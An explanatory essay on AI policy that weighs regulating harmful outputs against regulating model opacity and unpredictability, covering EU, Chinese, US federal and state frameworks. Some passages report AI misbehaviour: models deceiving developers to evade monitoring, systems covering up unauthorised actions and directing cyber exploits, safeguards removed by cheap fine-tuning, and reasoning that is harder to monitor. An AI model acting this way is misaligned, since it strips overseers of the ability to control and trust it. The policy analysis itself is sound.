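Under HUDERIA, how much a technical risk factor matters depends on the setting. Its examples range from a 60-employee charity's chatbot that helps survivors of domestic violence find shelters to a government identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people. Poor reliability could hurt people in both cases, but many more in the second. HUDERIA also prompts assessors to consider whether something other than AI would meet the need, which could remove the technical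 risk altogether.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* separates technical risks from risks in use more explicitly. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published this first version in September 2024. The framework's list of "inherent" risks, which come from models, data and computer systems, includes poor explainability, weak robustness and unreliable output. A separate list of application risks includes fraud and other crime, disinformation and help with making weapons.

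TC260 pairs these risks with countermeasures. Developers should constantly improve explainability and predictability to reduce opacity, and clearly explain a system's structure, reasoning and results. The document sets no minimum level, so it would be hard to show that a developer had failed. The measures for applications are more concrete. Providers should remove features that people might abuse, keep services within a preset scope and trace who uses a system for dangerous purposes.

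The two lists do not exactly match the distinction between intrinsic properties and harmful outputs. The inherent risks include companies collecting personal data without consent and foreign export restrictions interrupting the supply of chips. Discrimination appears on both lists, as a flaw in algorithms and as an ethical risk of using them. The application list includes the risk of AI escaping human control, although that would depend heavily on how a model behaves.

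The first version also combines the two approaches by recommending registration both for systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold and for systems in particular industries. This could cover a powerful model before anyone has chosen a use for it, as well as a weak model that a hospital relies on.

TC260 issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a third category of risk, covering AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. The new version also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the system's level of intelligence and two aspects of its setting, the application and the scale of use.

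Version 2.0 also gives more attention to extreme risks. It discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons in more detail and puts human control first in a new set of principles for trustworthy AI, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

HUDERIA and the Chinese framework would treat some systems differently, such as an opaque model that schedules a factory's machines and has no effect on anyone's rights. A HUDERIA assessor would have little to report, but under the Chinese framework the model's poor explainability would be a risk in itself.

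The Chinese framework is not binding, and the country's binding rules have a different emphasis. Sheehan and Singer find that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for those rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. China has therefore mostly made binding law about outputs, while covering inherent risks through guidance and technical standards. That could change, because guidance can become standards quickly in China. TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement version 1.0 within four months, and some standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect.

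### Federal policy in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about speeding up AI development, but one passage is unusually direct about opacity and unpredictability. It says "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan presents this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

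The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but does not require companies to understand a model before they sell it. CSIS notes that few concrete details have emerged about how the administration will carry out these recommendations.

The plan's recommendations on harmful outputs are mixed. It recommends removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. But it also calls for action against deepfakes in court evidence, and for federal agencies to buy only language models free of ideological bias. The passage on poorly understood models is therefore weak evidence that the administration puts intrinsic properties first. It does show that a government can take opacity seriously for practical reasons while opposing most regulation.

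The administration did intervene once a model's capabilities alarmed it. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary scheme. On June 12 the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public entirely.

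The government acted because of what the models could do, before any disaster had occurred. It was responding to an intrinsic property of the models, though that property was a dangerous capability rather than opacity or unpredictability. Bullock, a legal researcher, criticises the government for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

### State frontier laws

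California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". California defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

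The law therefore selects models by a technical feature, but the risks it addresses are extremely large harms. Opacity and unpredictability matter only if they could contribute to one of those harms. An algorithm like the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would fall far below the compute threshold, and discrimination against jobseekers by a frontier model would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

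California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most kinds of incident involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if this has not hurt anyone. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

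New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed with SB 315. Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and blamed Congress and the president for not passing a similar law (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier efforts of this kind.

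Illinois adds outside audits from 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that auditors will review whether a developer is complying with its own policies. That is different from checking whether the policies are good enough, or whether anyone understands the model. Bullock also expects trouble because developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to cause the least inconvenience. The state has no explicit power to write more detailed rules.

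Supporters of these laws see disclosure as a sensible response to uncertainty. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as a way to avoid the risks of both locking in bad policies by legislating early and leaving people unprotected by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it.

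A disclosure law can work poorly if companies disclose little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, the developer of Grok, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This criticism is fair to the three state laws, which mostly hold companies to standards the companies write themselves. It is less fair to the EU, where developers of the most capable models must by law reduce systemic risk as well as describe it.

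California may soon go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced plans for baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that the plans also include an emergency power to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown provision, and CSIS found that newer bills in four states dropped the idea.

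These proposals would regulate the technical properties of AI systems much more directly than SB 53. A cap on self-improvement would limit what developers may build, regardless of its intended use. But California still makes rules about harm to users, including a law requiring safeguards for children who use chatbots. The frontier laws are only one part of state AI policy, so they do not show which kind of risk a state considers more important.

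### Federal bills

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by December 2026. The proposal with the most detailed public discussion is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which a Republican and a Democrat in the House released as a draft in June. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that another House proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

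*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft of a Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care concerns the harm a company could cause, while blocking a release would require officials to judge a model before it had caused any harm. Senator Maria Cantwell had also put forward a frontier AI framework by October. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), a response written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law should replace the costly patchwork of state rules. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

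The Great American AI Act would make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as the states do. Unlike the states, it would also have licensed auditors regularly judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would write rules for the auditors and receive $100 million a year. Bullock considers this the best federal framework so far, but notes that while the Center could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, it might have no clear power to act if the company ignored the auditor's findings. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

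In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still apply general laws and regulate at least some activities after a model's release. This would roughly divide the two kinds of risk, with the federal government overseeing how developers train and test models and states dealing with much of what happens when people use them.

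The division would be hard to apply to bias, which can begin in training and cause harm years later. A state could still enforce a general law against hiring discrimination when an employer used AI. But the draft's definition of development includes testing a model before release against safety or capability thresholds, so the draft might override a state law that made developers test for bias at that stage. Bullock finds no consensus on which state laws the draft would override, and expects that courts would probably not limit it to the three frontier laws.

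## The case for putting harmful outputs first

On the outputs-first view, a lender that rejects an applicant because of her race commits the same wrong whether it relied on a language model, a spreadsheet or a clerk. Legal scholars call a rule technology-neutral if it governs conduct and consequences regardless of the tool used. A technology-specific rule governs a particular method or design, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing.

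### Two camps

Supporters of this view disagree about how much regulation it implies. Rights advocates want strict protection wherever AI affects people, including bans on some uses. Advocates of light regulation want the authorities to enforce existing law against misuse and leave developers free to build.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, sets out a version of the rights advocates' position for Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation. Public bodies would have to assess a system's effect on human rights before using it and obtain approval for each use. Approval for a system that posed a high risk to rights would expire after a set period unless an authority renewed it. An independent regulator could block a system altogether. The state and its suppliers would have to look for problems, so the people affected would not have to discover and prove them.

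The paper also sorts public tasks by how much they vary and how badly a mistake could affect someone's rights. It rejects AI for varied tasks in which mistakes could infringe rights, and accepts it for routine tasks in which they probably would not. Routine tasks with high stakes, which might include screening benefit claims, are harder to judge because staff who see a system get nearly everything right may stop checking it. Even a fully transparent system could fail this test, because the test depends on the task and the consequences of error.

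In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for light regulation on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). If someone attacks a person with a hammer, he argues, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Lawmakers likewise didn't regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, but applied ordinary law to the people who used them. Perault would train prosecutors to handle AI cases and add new laws only where evidence showed a need. He also argues that rules on development favour large companies, since a start-up cannot assign dozens of lawyers to compliance.

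Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, similarly worries that if the makers of general tools were liable for what others did with them, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. But he would regulate high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, which brings him closer to the rights advocates.

The history of regulation is more mixed than the hammer example suggests. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, Kaminski notes that the United States keeps medicines and nuclear reactors out of general use until regulators judge them safe enough. Anyone who compares AI to a hammer therefore has to explain why AI is more like a hammer than a medicine.

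Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* highlights the thesis that rules based on use may sound friendlier to the market but often reach much further. A rule for every employer, bank and landlord that uses AI covers many more organisations than a rule for the few companies that train the largest models.

### Interested parties

Many people who promote light regulation would profit from it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and rules on development could raise those companies' costs. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the firm and figures from OpenAI were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that had raised $100 million to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan,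 2026) described super PACs with this backing as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

Some AI money also supports tighter rules. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. The money did not reliably win seats. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost their races.

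An investor's financial interest is a reason to check claims that come mainly from investors, such as how much a rule would cost a start-up, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. It also helps to look at which rules on uses an investor would accept. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to give enforcement agencies more money and staff, and to require extra protections for children who use AI. It also says AI should never shield anyone from liability. Under its plan, Congress would regulate development, while states would keep the power to police harmful uses. A super PAC that also fought state rules on uses would be working against that division.

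The roadmap also accepts a few rules on models. Developers of powerful models would publish basic facts, such as the models' intended uses and the period their training data covers. The roadmap also suggests that a federal office could test for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control. Among the rights advocates, Mackenzie-Gray Scott asks for regular audits of public algorithms.

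### Starting from the injury

Both camps start from the premise that governments regulate AI to protect people's rights, safety and property. Opacity and unpredictability matter because they can threaten those things. A law against opacity therefore helps only where opacity would have led to harm, whereas a law against the harm itself applies whenever it happens. For example, a welfare formula that openly deducted points for being born abroad would be easy to explain but would still violate the rights of everyone it penalised.

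Curl and Rozenshtein also argue for starting with harmful outputs, because lawmakers cannot write a good rule until they know what they want to prevent. Their example is algorithmic pricing, where a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. A lawmaker worried about the surveillance behind the prices would restrict data collection, while one worried about the cost to customers might restrict the price differences. Making the pricing model easier to understand would not necessarily address either concern.

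This reasoning establishes the purpose of policy, but not which rules best achieve it. Speed limits, for example, are meant to prevent injuries, and they do so by limiting how fast people drive. Supporters of the outputs-first view also need to show that authorities can detect and stop harmful conduct without regulating the technology behind it.

Supporters argue partly that an investigator can prove some harms without examining the model's inner workings. The Swedish benefits audit did this by comparing how often the system wrongly flagged different groups. A court or regulator with similar records could act before researchers work out how large models reach their results. The same method would work on a simple formula, a neural network or a team of caseworkers. Supporters also cite the harm that AI has already done.

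But the method needs records, and the Swedish agency did not want to release them. This strengthens the rights advocates' case against relying on existing law alone, since someone must have a duty to keep the evidence and hand it over. Existing law also has a gap in privacy cases. Kaminski doubts that American injury law would compensate many victims of privacy breaches by AI, because the harm is often small, cumulative and hard to trace to a cause. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a mere risk of future harm does not give someone standing to sue.

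### Why general-purpose models make poor targets

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to systems with many uses. Three of the four researchers work at universities, and the fourth, Solon Barocas, works at Microsoft Research. They distinguish a regulatory target, which is what a rule governs, from a regulatory objective, which is what the rule should achieve.

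For task-specific systems, a policy's target matches its objective fairly well. Software that scores job applicants, borrowers or tenants always helps someone make a decision about a person. It therefore raises the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability in each setting, and one set of rules can address them.

A general-purpose model can also help to choose tenants, but it has many other uses. If it writes children's stories, the concerns are unsuitable content and the rights of human authors. A lawyer drafting documents with it has to worry about invented facts and client confidentiality, and a programmer about security holes. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out the details that make each of these uses risky. According to Wang and colleagues, the uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing used to train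 it. They conclude that rules for the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Identical outputs can be harmless or harmful. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* gives the example of a chatbot that helps write a product review. A real customer may want help with the wording, while a spammer may want a hundred fake reviews. The model's developer can hardly tell these requests apart. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, targets fake reviews rather than the companies whose models could write them.

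Different uses also call for different expertise. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, points out that the same kind of recommendation algorithm may suggest investments on one site and posts on another. The financial regulator knows more about investments, and the FTC knows more about privacy and discrimination on social media. Diallo admits that splitting responsibility among agencies could leave gaps or inconsistent rules. She also says this approach requires stronger civil rights and consumer law, which would be hard to pass in the United States.

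Wang and colleagues probably understate what different uses of a model have in common. A model that often invents facts may do so in both legal documents and medical summaries, so a developer who fixed the problem could make both safer. But the seriousness of an invented fact depends on who relies on it, and a developer cannot learn that from the model alone.

Courts have generally been reluctant to hold the makers of telephones and computers responsible for crimes that people plan with them, partly because the makers cannot foresee each crime. But a few AI developers control the core components that everyone else builds on, and they decide which systems to release. Wang and colleagues therefore go beyond regulating how AI is used, and think these companies should share responsibility for harm caused further along.

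### Technical proxies and how people avoid them

A law that targets general-purpose models needs a way to identify the dangerous ones. Lawmakers often use training compute as a technical proxy for risk because officials can check it easily and apply it to every company in the same way. Wang and colleagues object that such proxies miss some dangerous models and include others that are not dangerous.

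| | Above the compute threshold | Below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Can do serious harm | A frontier model that helps plan cyberattacks | A cheap bot that spreads misinformation |
| Does little harm | A large climate model | A film recommender |

The rule works as intended in the top left and bottom right of this table, but it misses the misinformation bot and needlessly burdens the climate model. Lawmakers can reduce the needless burden with a narrower definition. The EU AI Act, for instance, applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose models, which should exclude most climate models. A narrower definition still doesn't cover harmful systems below the threshold.

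Proxies also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a particular ability every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A developer could then produce it without exceeding the EU's threshold, though it would be just as dangerous. Wang and colleagues say that some developers have already matched the most advanced systems with much less compute. Legislators can allow for this by letting officials revise the threshold or designate models on other grounds, as the EU does, but someone has to keep checking whether the proxy still works.

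Companies can also change their methods to escape a rule. European law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists change particular genes. Wang and colleagues describe how seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which exposes plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The producers could still obtain commercially useful traits, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations" because they comply with the text of a law while defeating its purpose.

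The crop example is a strong argument against rules that name a method. It applies less to rules that name a capability, since a developer could not avoid a limit on a model's ability to help design weapons just by training the model differently. Companies can also try to evade rules on uses, perhaps by claiming that a person made the final decision.

Diallo gives two examples of older laws that still applied after the technology changed. American health privacy law predates the common use of algorithms in hospitals, but it still governs how AI tools handle patients' data. In 2023, the US consumer finance regulator told lenders using AI that they still had to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, including its requirement to explain refusals. A rule about how lenders treat people can therefore discourage the use of opaque models, because a lender that cannot explain its decisions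 may have to stop using the model.

### When technology-specific rules are justified

Wang and colleagues accept technology-specific rules as a last resort if three conditions all hold, one of which is that technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for the risk. Their example is nuclear power, where a meltdown does severe and lasting damage, so governments control access to nuclear material and impose detailed safety procedures on each plant. The researchers see a parallel in AI that helps make biological weapons or escapes human control, because a penalty after the harm would come too late.

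Another condition is that the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself. AI-generated intimate images of real people meet this condition, since image generators make them instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. Governments already punish people who create or share such images, and could also require image generators to block them. People have found ways around existing filters, though Wang and colleagues think better ones are possible.

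Finally, the rule must do more good than harm. Supporters of bans on facial recognition argue that its threat to privacy and its role in wrongful arrests outweigh any gain in security, and some American states and cities have banned certain uses. This is harder to judge in biology, where a restriction that hindered weapon makers might also slow medical research.

These conditions would allow some existing rules for frontier models and count against others. A compute threshold meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons has a fair chance of meeting them, but one meant to stop discrimination does not, because equality law can deal with discrimination directly.

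The most extreme risks are hard to fit into this scheme. Wang and colleagues say that catastrophic harms have little or no historical record, so their probability is nearly impossible to estimate precisely. Yet they want evidence that a harm is plausible before regulators target the technology. Two people could accept all three conditions and still disagree about whether to regulate a model that might evade human control, if one accepts laboratory evidence and the other wants a real incident.

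### Repairing a system or refusing to use it

Rights advocates also object that focusing on technical properties may lead engineers to improve a system that nobody should use. Kaminski develops this point in her criticism of risk regulation, in which regulators measure and reduce a technology's risks but generally accept the technology itself. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, meaning that it tries to fix a technology so that people can use it.

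Amsterdam spent years trying to make a model for scoring welfare applicants explainable and fair, then shelved it. The city might have avoided that work if its council had first asked whether to score applicants at all. But careful testing persuaded the city to stop.

Kaminski's second concern is measurement. Risk regulation works best on harms that people can count, such as crashes or wrong doses of medicine, but loss of dignity or autonomy is much harder to count. The draft of the EU AI Act that she examined required developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. She asks how anyone could do that for an affront to dignity. An applicant whom a machine rejects without a hearing may feel wronged even if the system's error rate is low, and an average across all applicants would not show this.

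Numbers can also obscure political choices, such as which of two conflicting measures of fairness a system should satisfy. That choice determines who bears the system's mistakes, but it may look like a technical decision if a private standards body makes it. Risk regulation also seldom compensates the people it fails to protect. Lawsuits can compensate them, and also show regulators where the rules are failing.

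These criticisms apply to more than rules about opacity and robustness, since Kaminski's examples include laws that start from particular uses and then ask companies to assess and reduce the risks. A rights assessment can also become a search for small repairs unless someone has the power to refuse the system, a power Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes. Kaminski herself says risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways. Her argument supports bans and compensation better than it supports outputs-first policy in general.

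### Uses that nobody can list

A common objection is that regulators cannot govern the uses of a general-purpose model because nobody can list them in advance. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people might use the same model in healthcare one day and space exploration the next, and he compared regulating each use to a losing game of whac-a-mole (testimony published by openparliament.ca). He limited this argument to the more extreme risks.

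The objection is strong against laws that depend on a list, such as the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. But most technology-neutral laws don't need one. Fraud law does not list every way to deceive someone, so it covered scams that use AI-generated voices before the technology existed.

Regulators can also ask users to state what they will use a system for. Under Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposal, a public body would have to specify what it wanted a system to do and get fresh approval before using it for anything else. A welfare agency with permission to summarise letters would need new approval to start scoring claimants. Nobody would have to predict every possible use, because unapproved uses would be prohibited. This works for public bodies and perhaps for licensed businesses such as banks, but it would not stop a criminal with a downloaded model.

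A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that to certify a model as safe in advance, regulators would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes evaluating models continuously in real use, much as governments oversee drivers and doctors. Wang and colleagues add that general tests of ability are often poor predictors of how a model will perform a particular job, since small changes in instructions or extra training can alter its behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies rather than choosing between regulating models and regulating uses.

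For extreme risks, Wang and colleagues suggest looking beyond the model to what they call the risk chain, the steps from an intention to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, then biological data such as a genome, then a live organism to grow, test and release. Each step takes knowledge, money or materials. Governments can screen orders for dangerous materials, license researchers and secure laboratories without deciding which AI models are dangerous.

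They also warn that AI could weaken these barriers by combining several steps into one, finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials, or saving an attacker time and money. Regulators would therefore need to check which barriers still work as models improve. If AI makes expert knowledge easy to obtain, for example, controls on laboratory materials become more important.

This approach suits biology because an attacker eventually has to handle physical material. Someone planning a cyberattack may need only a computer and a connection, and so may a model acting without human control. Those threats face fewer barriers outside the model that could be strengthened, so the outputs-first approach is less useful against them.

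## The case for putting unpredictability and opacity first

A rule against harmful conduct works by deterring or stopping someone. If a model does something that neither its user nor its developer intended, officials may have no grounds to act under such a rule until after the damage. Supporters of the properties-first view therefore want policy to address unpredictability and opacity while developers are still building a system.

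The most detailed legal argument for putting unpredictability and opacity first comes from the American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, overseeing its design, training and testing as well as its uses. They would keep laws against particular harms, such as AI fraud, but don't think those laws are enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tackling opacity in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

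### One cause behind many harms

A delivery app asks for a tip because a programmer wrote code to make it do so. Developers of generative AI set up the conditions in which a model learns, but they don't write its behaviour line by line. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the trellis but not the exact shape of the branches. As a result, nobody can say precisely why a model produces one word rather than another.

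Amodei traces several problems to the opacity of AI models. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, because they cannot see what it is computing. They also cannot be sure that it will refuse to help make a weapon, because they discover each trick for getting past its safeguards (a "jailbreak") only by trying it. Some companies keep AI out of financial and safety-critical work because they cannot limit its mistakes. A reliable way to examine models could help with all these problems, whereas a regulator who dealt only with outputs would have to respond to each new jailbreak separately.

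Suppose 200 companies build products on one model that sometimes invents facts. A regulator who works product by product may have to find the fault 200 times and persuade 200 companies to add checks. If the model's developer finds the cause and removes it, every product benefits.

Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and costly and could leave gaps, while a single approval process could consider many risks together. Speed matters because the technology changes quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He points out that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

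The argument depends on the claim that these harms share a cause. Arbel and colleagues say that many risks are inherent in AI, including job losses and the exposure of private facts that a system infers from someone's data. Neither of these requires opacity or unpredictability. A predictable model could replace an accountant, and a fully understood image generator could still make fake nude pictures. Work on intrinsic properties helps most with errors, jailbreaks and unintended behaviour, and least when a system works as its developer intended.

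### Behaviour that nobody planned

Arbel and colleagues argue for regulating AI models themselves because even developers do not know everything their models can do. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT as a language model, and people later found that it could play chess well. This argument is stronger than pointing to the huge number of uses for a general-purpose model. That number is not enough to justify regulating the model itself, because a law can cover new uses without listing them, as fraud law does with new kinds of fraud.

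Other people can also change a model once its developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment with a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused when someone asked how to acquire live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training to remove the safeguards, and the altered model offered advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon.

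The experiment is good evidence for oversight before release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users downloaded BERT, a popular language model, 38 million times in February 2024. The experiment is weaker evidence for putting opacity first, because someone else could have retrained Meta's original model even if Meta had understood it perfectly. Restricting which weights companies may publish would address the problem more directly, and Arbel and colleagues also favour that.

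AI systems can also go wrong during training. OpenAI researchers were once training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a coding error reversed the scores. The model instead learned to write fluent text of the kind people rated worst, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an event as a major accident, even though it happened inside a laboratory. They want oversight at every stage from a system's architecture to its deployment, because some errors may be impossible to fix later.

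A law about harmful outputs would probably not have covered this incident, since the public never received the text. But the researchers could see that something was wrong without understanding the model's internal workings. A subtler error, such as one that made a model behave badly only in rare situations, would be a better argument for examining how the model works.

### Evidence that opacity hides

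Opacity can also make it hard to prove that anyone has broken the law. In the benefits example, the auditor could show that the detector wrongly flagged group B too often, but not which people the gap had affected. If the agency could not trace why the detector had wrongly flagged a particular woman, a court would have little evidence of discrimination against her, even if she had suffered it.

Rights advocates can reply that agencies should keep records and disclose them. The records would reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but they might not settle an individual's claim. Opacity therefore weakens some of the rights that the outputs-first view is meant to protect. Arbel and colleagues add that courts will probably be short of resources, and that people will often struggle to trace an AI harm to a particular wrongdoer. They value lawsuits for compensating victims and exposing misconduct,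 but don't think lawsuits are enough on their own.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to the possibility that a model might deceive people or seek power. He compares testing for deception by talking to the model to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of such behaviour in truly real-world conditions, partly because researchers could not see inside the models.

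An obvious weakness of this argument is that if opacity explains why there is no evidence of danger, a lack of evidence can never count against the danger. Amodei acknowledged this problem, and sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability researchers that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). These incidents show that unintended behaviour is no longer only a theoretical concern, though they do not show that models have a general drive for power. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did.

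Lindsey also reports that some newer models are harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will learn less from what models write and will depend more on examining their internal computations.

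### When nobody knows the odds

Regulators often compare dangers by multiplying how likely each one is by how bad it would be:

expected harm = probability × severity

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) explains that risk-based regulators must decide who is at risk and how much risk is acceptable. They then assess and categorize the dangers and direct their resources accordingly. This approach suits the European meat industry, where inspectors can check for known bacteria such as salmonella. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry argues that some AI technologies instead present deep uncertainty, where nobody can calculate how likely a bad outcome is or how much damage it would do.

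Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster in a given year is above one in 10,000. If one expert puts that chance at one in a million, the expected harm is $10 million a year, a hundredth of the rule's cost. If another puts it at one in a hundred, the expected harm is $100 billion, a hundred times the cost. A government cannot use this calculation to decide which expert to believe, and a new and poorly understood system has no long record from which to estimate the chance.

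Arbel and colleagues recommend a precautionary approach in this situation. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Under one version, the maximin rule, a government chooses the policy whose worst plausible result is least bad.

| Policy | If advanced AI turns out to be safe | If it turns out to be catastrophic without precautions |
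|---|---|---|
| Require strong evidence of safety before release | The benefits arrive later | Society has a better chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| Release first and respond to harm | The benefits arrive sooner | Catastrophe |

The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours putting unpredictability and opacity first because the worst result of that policy is a delay or a reduced chance of catastrophe, rather than catastrophe itself. The rule is attractive when nobody knows how likely each scenario is, because it doesn't depend on those probabilities. But it also ignores the benefits lost to delay, and people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology.

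Caution also has a worst case, in which a government that slowed AI might lack a tool it needed to stop a pandemic. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation need not mean a ban, and that officials could relax the rules in an emergency. They also argue that later generations could speed up AI development, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. A critic might object that emergency changes would come too late to develop the tool. Arbel and colleagues answer that a marginal gain in preparedness cannot justify leaving AI unregulated. This is a good reply to someone who wants no regulation, but it doesn't show how strict the rules should be.

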